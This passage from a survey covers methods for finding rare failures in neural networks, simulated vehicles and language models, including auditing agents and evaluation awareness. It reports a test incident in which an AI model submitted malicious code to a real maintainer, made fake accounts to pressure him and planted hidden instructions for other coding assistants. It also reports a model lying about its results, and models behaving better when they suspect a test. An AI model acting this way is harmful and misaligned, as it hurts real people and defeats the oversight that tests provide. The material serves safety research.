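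David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the plan can succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique that ARC recommends, Matolcsi points out that an explanation is useless if finding it takes too much computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that causes a catastrophe.

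The search therefore has to leave some facts unexplained, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if it also leaves "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained, it will miss a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to tell which facts can safely be left unexplained.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything the model computes and to accept as given only facts about the data it learned from. One simple fact of this kind is that "Obama" follows "Barack." The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts wouldn't accept it as given. ARC also wants to build one explanation during training, about as large as the network, that helps answer most questions about the network. It no longer plans to divide a budget between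 the things to explain.

This gives a clearer answer to Matolcsi's question but makes the task larger, as the reply concedes. For instance, ARC would have to explain how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and its answer would have to be more accurate than one measured by playing the games.

Watching a network train may be necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If that happened to a network's weights, analyzing the finished network wouldn't help. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

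### Is the estimate itself too hard to compute?

Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate some of the probabilities involved, such as the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and an estimate would have to cover them all. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

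The formal version of this objection is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, but replies that an estimate only has to use the information that went into making the model. Its example is a model that fails whenever its input satisfies a logical formula made of many clauses, each with three variables. Each clause holds for 7/8 of inputs, so if the formula has 100 clauses and was chosen at random, the expected failure probability is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, about 1.6 in a million. That is a reasonable estimate even though the exact answer is infeasible to compute. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate would be far too low, but a record of the training would reveal the selection.

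Even an accurate estimate might not reveal a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048. If the test distribution inserts random numbers of the right length, a correct factor would appear about once in 10³⁰⁸ draws. The estimated failure probability would be so small that training to reduce it would hardly change the model. Hilton suggests defining the distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with 100 zeros, so that an estimator could analyze these inputs without producing any. But the tester would first have to suspect that kind of trigger. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 said that one of the most serious concerns was tiny estimates getting "lost in the noise".

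Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets, that good explanations of neural networks exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

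### What would a proof cost?

ARC's estimates can be wrong if an assumption such as independence is false. A proof would remove that risk. In 2024, Gross and colleagues used interpretability to prove lower limits on the accuracy of small networks that were built like language models and trained to output the largest number in a list.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. If each number can take 64 values, this is manageable for lists of four numbers, since there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, of them. But there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten, which is too many to check. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works, for example that it attends most to the largest number. It can then cover many lists with one calculation.

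Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter limits on accuracy. But shortening a proof generally weakened its guarantee. A limit on accuracy is also of little use for estimating the risk of very rare failures unless it is extremely tight. For example, a proof that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs allows a failure probability of up to 5%.

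The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern accumulated. Suppose an explanation leaves 64 such errors in a score, each as large as 0.1 in either direction. A proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total error of 6.4, much as the verified bounds on sparse autoencoders allow for the worst combination of activations. If the errors are independent, their total is typically only about 0.8. A mechanistic estimate that assumes independence can be far more useful, but it will be wrong if training has made the errors push the score in the same direction.

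## How are rare situations found for vehicles, aircraft and simulated agents?

A self-driving car or an aircraft acts many times a minute, and each action affects the situation it faces next. When it crashes, the cause is often a sequence of events that would each have been harmless alone. Researchers look for such sequences in simulators, where they can control the surroundings and crashes do no damage. But they can't try every sequence, because if ten things could happen at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ sequences to try.

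The worst case is often a poor target for this search, because a simulator can make almost any vehicle crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. The tested car can't avoid the collision, so the result reveals nothing about how well it drives. They look instead for the *most likely failure path*, the sequence of disturbances that maximises

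p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, and x is the disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's action. The probabilities p come from data or expert judgement.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent controls the disturbances while the system under test responds as usual. The agent chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves forward one step, and the agent receives a reward. Over many runs it learns which choices earn the most. The reward has three parts:

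- log p(x | s) at each step, which favours likely disturbances
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty of −d if it doesn't, where d measures how far the run was from failing

Suppose a self-driving car is following another car. At each of three steps, the car in front keeps its speed (probability 0.9), brakes gently (0.09) or brakes hard (0.01). Because of a fault, the self-driving car barely reacts to gentle braking, so the gap shrinks. The table uses a bonus of 100 to compare two sequences that cause a crash and one that doesn't.

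| Car in front | Probability | Result | Sum of logs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, hard, hard | 0.000001 | Crash at high speed | −13.8 | 86.2 |
| Gentle, gentle, hard | 0.000081 | Crash at low speed | −9.4 | 90.6 |
| Steady, steady, hard | 0.0081 | Stops 2 metres short | −4.8 | −6.8 |

A search for the most violent crash would return the first sequence. Adaptive stress testing ranks the second higher, which is 81 times as likely and exposes the fault. The bonus has to be large, because with a bonus of 0 the near miss would score higher than either crash.

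The failure probability is the total probability of all paths that end in failure, not just the most likely one. When disturbances vary continuously, as wind speed does, p is a probability density and is useful mainly for ranking paths.

With some simulators, the agent can't see the internal state, so it chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it. It explores the possible seeds with a tree search similar to those used by programs that play Go.

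### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

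These percentages don't measure how often ACAS X fails in use, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision.

Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X instructed a simulated pilot to climb, but the pilot took five seconds to respond. By then the aircraft had dropped below the other one, so the climb took it back towards that aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages and an instruction to fly at the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

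Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was replacing, did not. They ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded the agent when only ACAS X failed. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 paths in which only ACAS X failed and, after swapping the two systems, 39 in which only TCAS failed. This agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall. One reason ACAS X still did worse in some situations is that it waits longer before giving an instruction, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

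### Predicting failures from weaker agents

Testers can tell from the distance between two aircraft whether their search is getting closer to a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied cases where the tester learns only whether the agent failed. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. After about 300,000 training runs, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 runs, so there were far too few falls to learn from.

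Earlier versions of the same agents had failed much more often, and the training records contained those failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose. To find a failure in the final agent, they generated many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

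The researchers used the predictor for importance sampling to estimate the failure probability. They sampled each starting condition in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted risk. If two starts were equally likely but one had 100 times the predicted risk, it was sampled ten times as often. The square root gives the least noisy estimate when the same start can fail in one run and succeed in the next. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three 95% of the time.

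| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimate its probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate its probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median reduction in the effort needed to find a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Measured in computing time, including the time to train the predictor, the median reductions were 27-fold and 61-fold.

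The predictor has to get the relative risks of different starts right, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate. The weaker agents also have to fail in similar ways to the final one. Replaying old failures can miss new ones. It found no failures in one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those exact starts. The predictor can generalise to similar starts, but it would be little help if training had removed the old weaknesses and created an unrelated one. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

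### Traffic that becomes dangerous at critical moments

Uesato and colleagues changed only how each run began. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues changed how other vehicles behaved during a drive. Their simulated traffic copied recorded human driving almost all the time. At critical moments, a trained network set the probability that one nearby vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

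This also keeps the importance weights stable over a long drive. Most steps follow the natural probabilities and have a weight of 1, so only the few altered steps affect the overall weight.

Training the network was difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful. In a simpler task, where the aim was only to cause crashes, Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which nothing critical happened and connected the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas a network trained on all the data made no progress. To estimate the crash rate, they also had to collect training data with a fixed strategy. A network that learned from traffic it was controlling could miss a kind of crash and never encounter it again, which made the estimate too low.

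In a basic test on a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic. The number of 400-metre drives needed for an estimate within about 30% fell from 190 million to 91,000, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. This factor was smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes had unequal weights. For 25-kilometre trips, the factor was about 940.

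To check for bias, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the trained traffic matched ordinary traffic on the rate of each type of crash, such as rear-end and sideswipe collisions, within the precision of the test. It also matched on speed differences at impact and the distribution of near misses. This is a much stronger check than comparing only the total crash rates, which could match even if one type of crash were too common and another too rare.

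### Searching for many different failures

To repair a system, a developer needs to know the different ways it fails, but a search for the most likely failure may keep finding versions of the same one. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that stores the worst situation found in each of many categories. They tested it on TiZero, a leading AI for simulated 11-a-side football that had trained for 45 days.

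MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball starts. It also uses 51 reference players, comprising 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. Each combination has its own slot. The program picks a stored situation, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and calculates

regret = score of the reference player against TiZero − score of TiZero against itself

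Scoring a goal counts as 1 and conceding one as −1. A new situation replaces the one in its slot if it has higher regret. Slightly bad situations can therefore lead to much worse ones, and a failure near one goal doesn't displace a different failure near the other.

In about 90% of the situations found, a supposedly weaker reference player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also struggled to stop opponents who ran slowly with the ball, perhaps because its own players always sprinted. In randomly chosen situations, the reference players did slightly worse than TiZero on average, so random testing would have suggested that TiZero was better everywhere.

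The exploiters that beat KataGo had to steer the game into a losing position, whereas MADRID places the players directly in such positions. This is faster, but some of the positions might never arise in a match. MADRID also doesn't estimate how likely each position is, so the 90% applies only to the situations it collected and is not TiZero's failure rate in matches.

### Sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood

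Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, combined variety with probability. They trained a diffusion model to generate sequences of sensor errors that would make a simulated car collide with another at an intersection. A perfect sampler would generate each sequence in proportion to

P(collision | errors) × P(errors)

so common failures would appear often and rare ones occasionally. Training resembles multilevel splitting. The model generates error sequences, learns from the tenth that brought the cars closest together, and repeats this with stricter thresholds.

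To check the results, the researchers spent three weeks running ordinary simulations, including 707 million for the rarest scenario. The table shows how often collisions occurred with random errors and with generated errors. Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of real failures the generated failures capture.

| Other car comes from | Collisions per million random runs | Collisions with generated errors | Coverage |
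|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 0.90 |

The gain ranged from about six-fold for cars from the north to almost 150,000-fold for cars from the south. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the failures, found no failures for cars from the south and had lower coverage than the diffusion model wherever it did find failures. But the diffusion model's coverage was only 0.43 for cars from the west, so a tester who relied on it would miss much of the variety in those failures. Each scenario had its own model. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) explains that when the scenarios were combined, collisions with cars from the north were so common that they dominated the training data, and the model overlooked the other collisions.

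A short proof in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows how much such steering can raise the failure rate. Suppose failures occur only under certain conditions. If those conditions arise naturally with probability δ and then lead to failure with probability ε, the natural failure rate is δε. A sampler that produces the conditions with probability q raises the rate to qε. For example, if δ is one in 1,000, ε is 1% and q is one half, the rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 200. The rate can never exceed ε, because the sampler changes only how often the conditions arise.

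### Could any driver have avoided the crash?

Adversarial methods now dominate the generation of dangerous driving scenarios, according to *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026). Without limits, they often produce crashes that nobody could avoid. The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing discourages such crashes but doesn't exclude them. MADRID's regret gives some evidence that a better result was possible, because another player achieved it from the same position.

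Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, address avoidability directly. Their program controls one vehicle near the tested car. Twice a second, a model trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning, and the program considers only the 20 most likely. A second network estimates whether the tested car could still escape after each one:

V(s) = min over driving strategies of the worst safety violation from state s onwards

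If V(s) is 0 or less, some strategy avoids a crash. Among the moves that keep a crash avoidable, the program chooses the one that brings the two vehicles closest together. In tests on 2,000 recorded situations, Cui and colleagues report that their scenarios were solvable more often than those of earlier methods, and that the vehicles moved more realistically.

Neither limit is exact. The second network learned V from 300,000 simulated interactions, so it may wrongly classify some states. A move can be among the 20 most likely and still be improbable, and a series of such moves may be one that no human driver would make. Excluding unlikely moves also rules out some realistic behaviour, since real drivers sometimes swerve without warning.

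Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on the moment from which it is judged. A crash may be inevitable one second before impact but easy to prevent ten seconds earlier by slowing down. If the tested car drives itself into a hopeless position, the program must choose moves that make escape possible again, which could hide the car's mistake. Unavoidable crashes also harm passengers, so a developer who excludes them from a search for faults should still count them when estimating total risk.

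### When the simulator is wrong

A search for failures can find errors in the simulator instead of the system being tested. Some of the rare collisions that Wang, Schlichting and colleagues' model missed happened because the simulated cars steered abnormally after they had already hit each other. Missing those collisions did little harm, but a search that rewarded unusual outcomes might have concentrated on them.

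Small errors in the disturbance model can also change which path looks most likely. If the model doubles the probability of each of ten disturbances, the whole path looks 1,024 times too likely. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic. Those warnings make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less common, so some of the near-collisions were even rarer than the simulation indicated. The simulated pilots also obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise. These simplifications could have hidden other failures.

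Recent driving simulators still simplify other road users. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a diffusion model controls one hostile vehicle, the remaining vehicles follow a standard formula, and all other road users repeat recorded movements. A recorded pedestrian, for example, can't step back if the tested car behaves differently from the car in the recording.

Feng and colleagues reduced one source of error by putting a real car on two test tracks and feeding it simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, and estimated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each. To keep the number of tests manageable, they used a simplified model of human driving, so the crash rates don't apply directly to public roads. Their method also varied only the road layout and the other road users, so it could have missed failures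 that occur only in other conditions, such as fog.

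## How do auditing agents search language models for rare behaviour?

Nobody can list the conversations that a language model might have in the way that a tester of self-driving cars can list what other drivers might do. Some failures also appear only after many messages or late in a long task. An *auditing agent* is an AI system that invents test situations, converses with the model being tested (the *target*) and reports bad behaviour.

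The tester first describes a behaviour in ordinary words, for example that the target hides its own mistakes. The agent then invents a situation in which this might happen. It could tell the target that its job is to keep a small company's accounts, write messages as the owner, and make up a reply each time the target uses the bank's payment system. Partway through, the target learns that it paid an invoice twice, and the owner asks whether everything went well. Another model, the *judge*, reads and scores the transcript. If the target admitted the mistake, the agent changes the situation, perhaps by adding a threat to replace the target after its next error, and tries again.

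A high score shows the tester which transcript to read and check. The share of high scores doesn't show how often the model would fail in real use, because the agent chose the situations and kept changing them to make failures more likely.

### Training an investigator

Any capable language model can serve as the auditing agent. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to search for planted behaviours. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained models specially for the search. Their *investigator* receives a target behaviour and writes a prompt meant to produce it. Because it is trained on many behaviours, it can propose prompts for a new one immediately, whereas a gradient attack has to start a new search each time.

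In training, the investigator first imitated examples, some derived from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to write the kinds of prompt that had worked best. Because a model trained this way tends to keep using one successful strategy, the final stage penalised prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

The target behaviour can be an exact string or a description, which the researchers call a *rubric*. Rubrics are harder to check than exact strings because they need a judge. To test for false statements, the researchers drew 25 samples for each rubric and had a language model decide whether the answer contained the intended falsehood. They report success rates of 85% on false statements and 100% on a set of harmful requests.

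An investigator trained only by imitation can write prompts that target the wrong behaviour. Given a rubric describing a person who persistently picks at their skin and has tried to stop, one such investigator wrote a prompt about someone who can't let go of their possessions, and the target model generated a story about a box of old receipts. How well reinforcement learning corrects this depends on the accuracy of the judge that supplies the reward. If the judge accepts answers that merely resemble the rubric, the investigator can learn to elicit those.

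### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing agent. A researcher describes a situation in a short text, called a *seed*. Petri's agent then plays the users and tools over many messages, and a judge scores and summarises the target model's behaviour. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea with minutes of hands-on work. Petri found deception and whistleblowing in its first tests, which covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

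Petri 2.0 followed in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios and changes meant to make the tests look more realistic. In May, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the latest version, 3.0, separates the agent from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It no longer controls the tool's development, but it still runs its own audits and decides which results to publish.

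The judge's errors have different consequences in a search than in a measurement. In a search, a person can read the few transcripts that the judge flags, so false alarms mostly waste time. But a missed failure stays hidden, because hardly anyone reads the thousands of transcripts that the judge passes.

People can also wrongly overrule a judge. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) described testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. It cheated in only about 10% of runs. After skimming the runs the judge had flagged, peralice thought the judge was faulty, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had lied about the numbers its solutions used. The numbers it reported were slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

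### Making a new behaviour common

Developers often make a new version of a model by training an existing one further, which can add a fault that shows up only occasionally. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 post by Aranguri and McGrath, links this problem to incidents such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Aranguri and McGrath look for such faults by exaggerating whatever the training changed.

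At each step, both versions score every possible next token. The method samples from

amplified scores = new scores + α × (new scores − old scores)

Setting α to 0 gives the new version, and a larger α exaggerates the difference more. Suppose a user writes that they have lost their job, and the reply can begin with "Sorry" or "Good". The extra training left the score of "Sorry" at 10 but raised the score of "Good" from 0 to 3.

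| | Score of "Sorry" | Score of "Good" | Probability of "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 0 | 0.005% |
| New version | 10 | 3 | 0.09% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 10 | 9 | 27% |

A tester would need about 1,100 replies from the new version to expect one cruel opening, but only four with α = 2. The tester doesn't need to suspect cruelty in advance, because the method amplifies every change, including harmless ones, and someone then reads the results.

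The method can't help with a fault that both versions share. If "Good" had scored 3 in the old version too, the difference would be zero and the cruel reply would stay as rare as before. A large α can also produce text that neither version would ever write, so the tester should check how likely the new version on its own is to write each bad answer. In the example, that probability is 0.09%.

Amplification finds a behaviour but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Pernice and Aranguri say their extrapolation method, which estimates that rate, is closely related to amplification.

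*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) extends the idea with two methods. One also amplifies differences between token scores. The other subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the strongest component of the difference. The second method isolated behaviours that researchers had planted, which suggests that the extra training had concentrated its effect in a few directions in weight space.

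### Replaying a real failure

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to investigate an unplanned failure. Its *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking skill that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

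In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also used hidden instructions to try to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run with different information.

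When the record of an agent's task grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. This let the researchers edit the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They changed "personas" to "people", then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't reach the data.

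Starting from each edited summary, the researchers either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue for up to 50 turns. A version of Petri without internet access simulated the results of the model's actions. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

With roughly four of the 16 clarifications about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in only 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but chance can't explain a fall from 100%.

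These percentages apply only when an attack is already well under way, so they don't measure how likely Mythos 5 is to start one. By the time of the summary, Mythos 5 had opened an account and posted a booby-trapped bug report on the maintainer's project. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but human programmers often keep such files. Mythos 5 also treated dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was fake, although the year was 2026.

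Every invalid reason supported going ahead. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. To check whether Mythos 5 had learned something new, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 assess the results of Mythos 5's actions in 25 replays. Opus 5 found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

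The researchers call this *motivated reasoning* and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect because they lack information about the training. The replays are much better evidence of which information stops the behaviour than of how the behaviour arose.

Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, it would harm real people. But this result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and little or none in the other three.

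### Was the incident an isolated case?

One transcript can't show how widespread a failure is, so the researchers also used an automated pipeline to write 100 different hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, as in the incident, and Petri simulated the rest. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it didn't try. It also shows how often each model stated that the results of its actions were made up.

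| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that results were made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
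| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, while Opus 5.5 never developed one. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because something got in the way, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable version, or an easier target, might remove that obstacle. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

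Repeated runs of the same exercise are not independent, so 300 runs without a failure are weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. The study also relied heavily on Opus 5, which played the agent, classified the transcripts and was one of the eight targets. If Opus 5 has a blind spot for some kind of bad behaviour, it could fail both to provoke that behaviour and to detect it.

Summaries of a model's reasoning can also mislead a judge. When the researchers replayed the incident using these summaries, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. A judge who mistook them for the target's own words could overestimate the target's caution.

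### When a model suspects a test

If a target model infers that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things that it wouldn't do to real people, and the test will overestimate the risk. A model that infers it is in a test of its *alignment* (whether it acts as its developers intend) may instead behave better than usual, which leads the test to underestimate the risk.

The first suspicion complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra, because the model might have held back if it had believed that the internet was real. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way. They also warn against excusing bad behaviour because a model called its surroundings simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, but the maintainer was real. OpenAI has reported that its models show signs of thinking they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal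 traffic, where the work is real.

Models' suspicion that they are in an alignment test makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. Mythos 5 wrote about this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. The later Claude models attacked far less but suspected a test far more often. Better training or better detection of tests could explain the lower attack rates. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which contributed more, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

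By December 2026, this suspicion had become almost constant in at least one test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model was convinced of this, or how often the suspicion changed its behaviour.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B that could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. In Anthropic's own audits, an AI investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each transcript for signs of such recognition, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internals link its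 awareness of a test to something it chose to do.

Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and 96% figures don't conflict, because they come from different tests that count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the measured failure rates for this effect.

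In a task designed to tempt a model to cheat, peralice added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This is direct evidence that telling a model about a test can change what it does, but it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

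The comparison would also miss part of the effect in a model that already treats nearly every run as a likely test. Telling such a model that it is being tested adds little, so the two rates will be close even if this tendency has lowered both. A tester would then need a version of the task that the model treats as real work.

### Making tests more realistic

Auditors can try to remove the cues that reveal a test, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced changes for this purpose. More realistic tests can't be a permanent fix, though, because the models that need testing also keep getting better at noticing inconsistencies. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident replays because the model so often recognised the simulation. AISI is still working on making its simulations more convincing.

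Testers can also start from real use instead of inventing situations, as OpenAI does in its *deployment simulation*. The company has applied this method to its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misaligned behaviour. Models identify real conversations as tests much less often than they do traditional evaluations, as the earlier figures for GPT-5.2 showed.

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the new model only has to write the next answer. Replaying an agent's run is harder because the new model may take an action that the earlier model never took, and the record contains no reply to that action. The reply has to be simulated, and each simulated reply gives the new model another chance to notice that something is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by basing the simulated replies on information from the original transcripts wherever they could. Mythos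 5 considered in only 9% of those replays whether the results of its actions were simulated.

Records of past use contain only situations that have already come up. The July incident began as a routine test, and a tester who had replayed only ordinary coding sessions might never have put Mythos 5 in a situation where attacking a stranger looked like the way to finish its task. An auditing agent can create that situation, but the target model is then more likely to suspect it is being tested.
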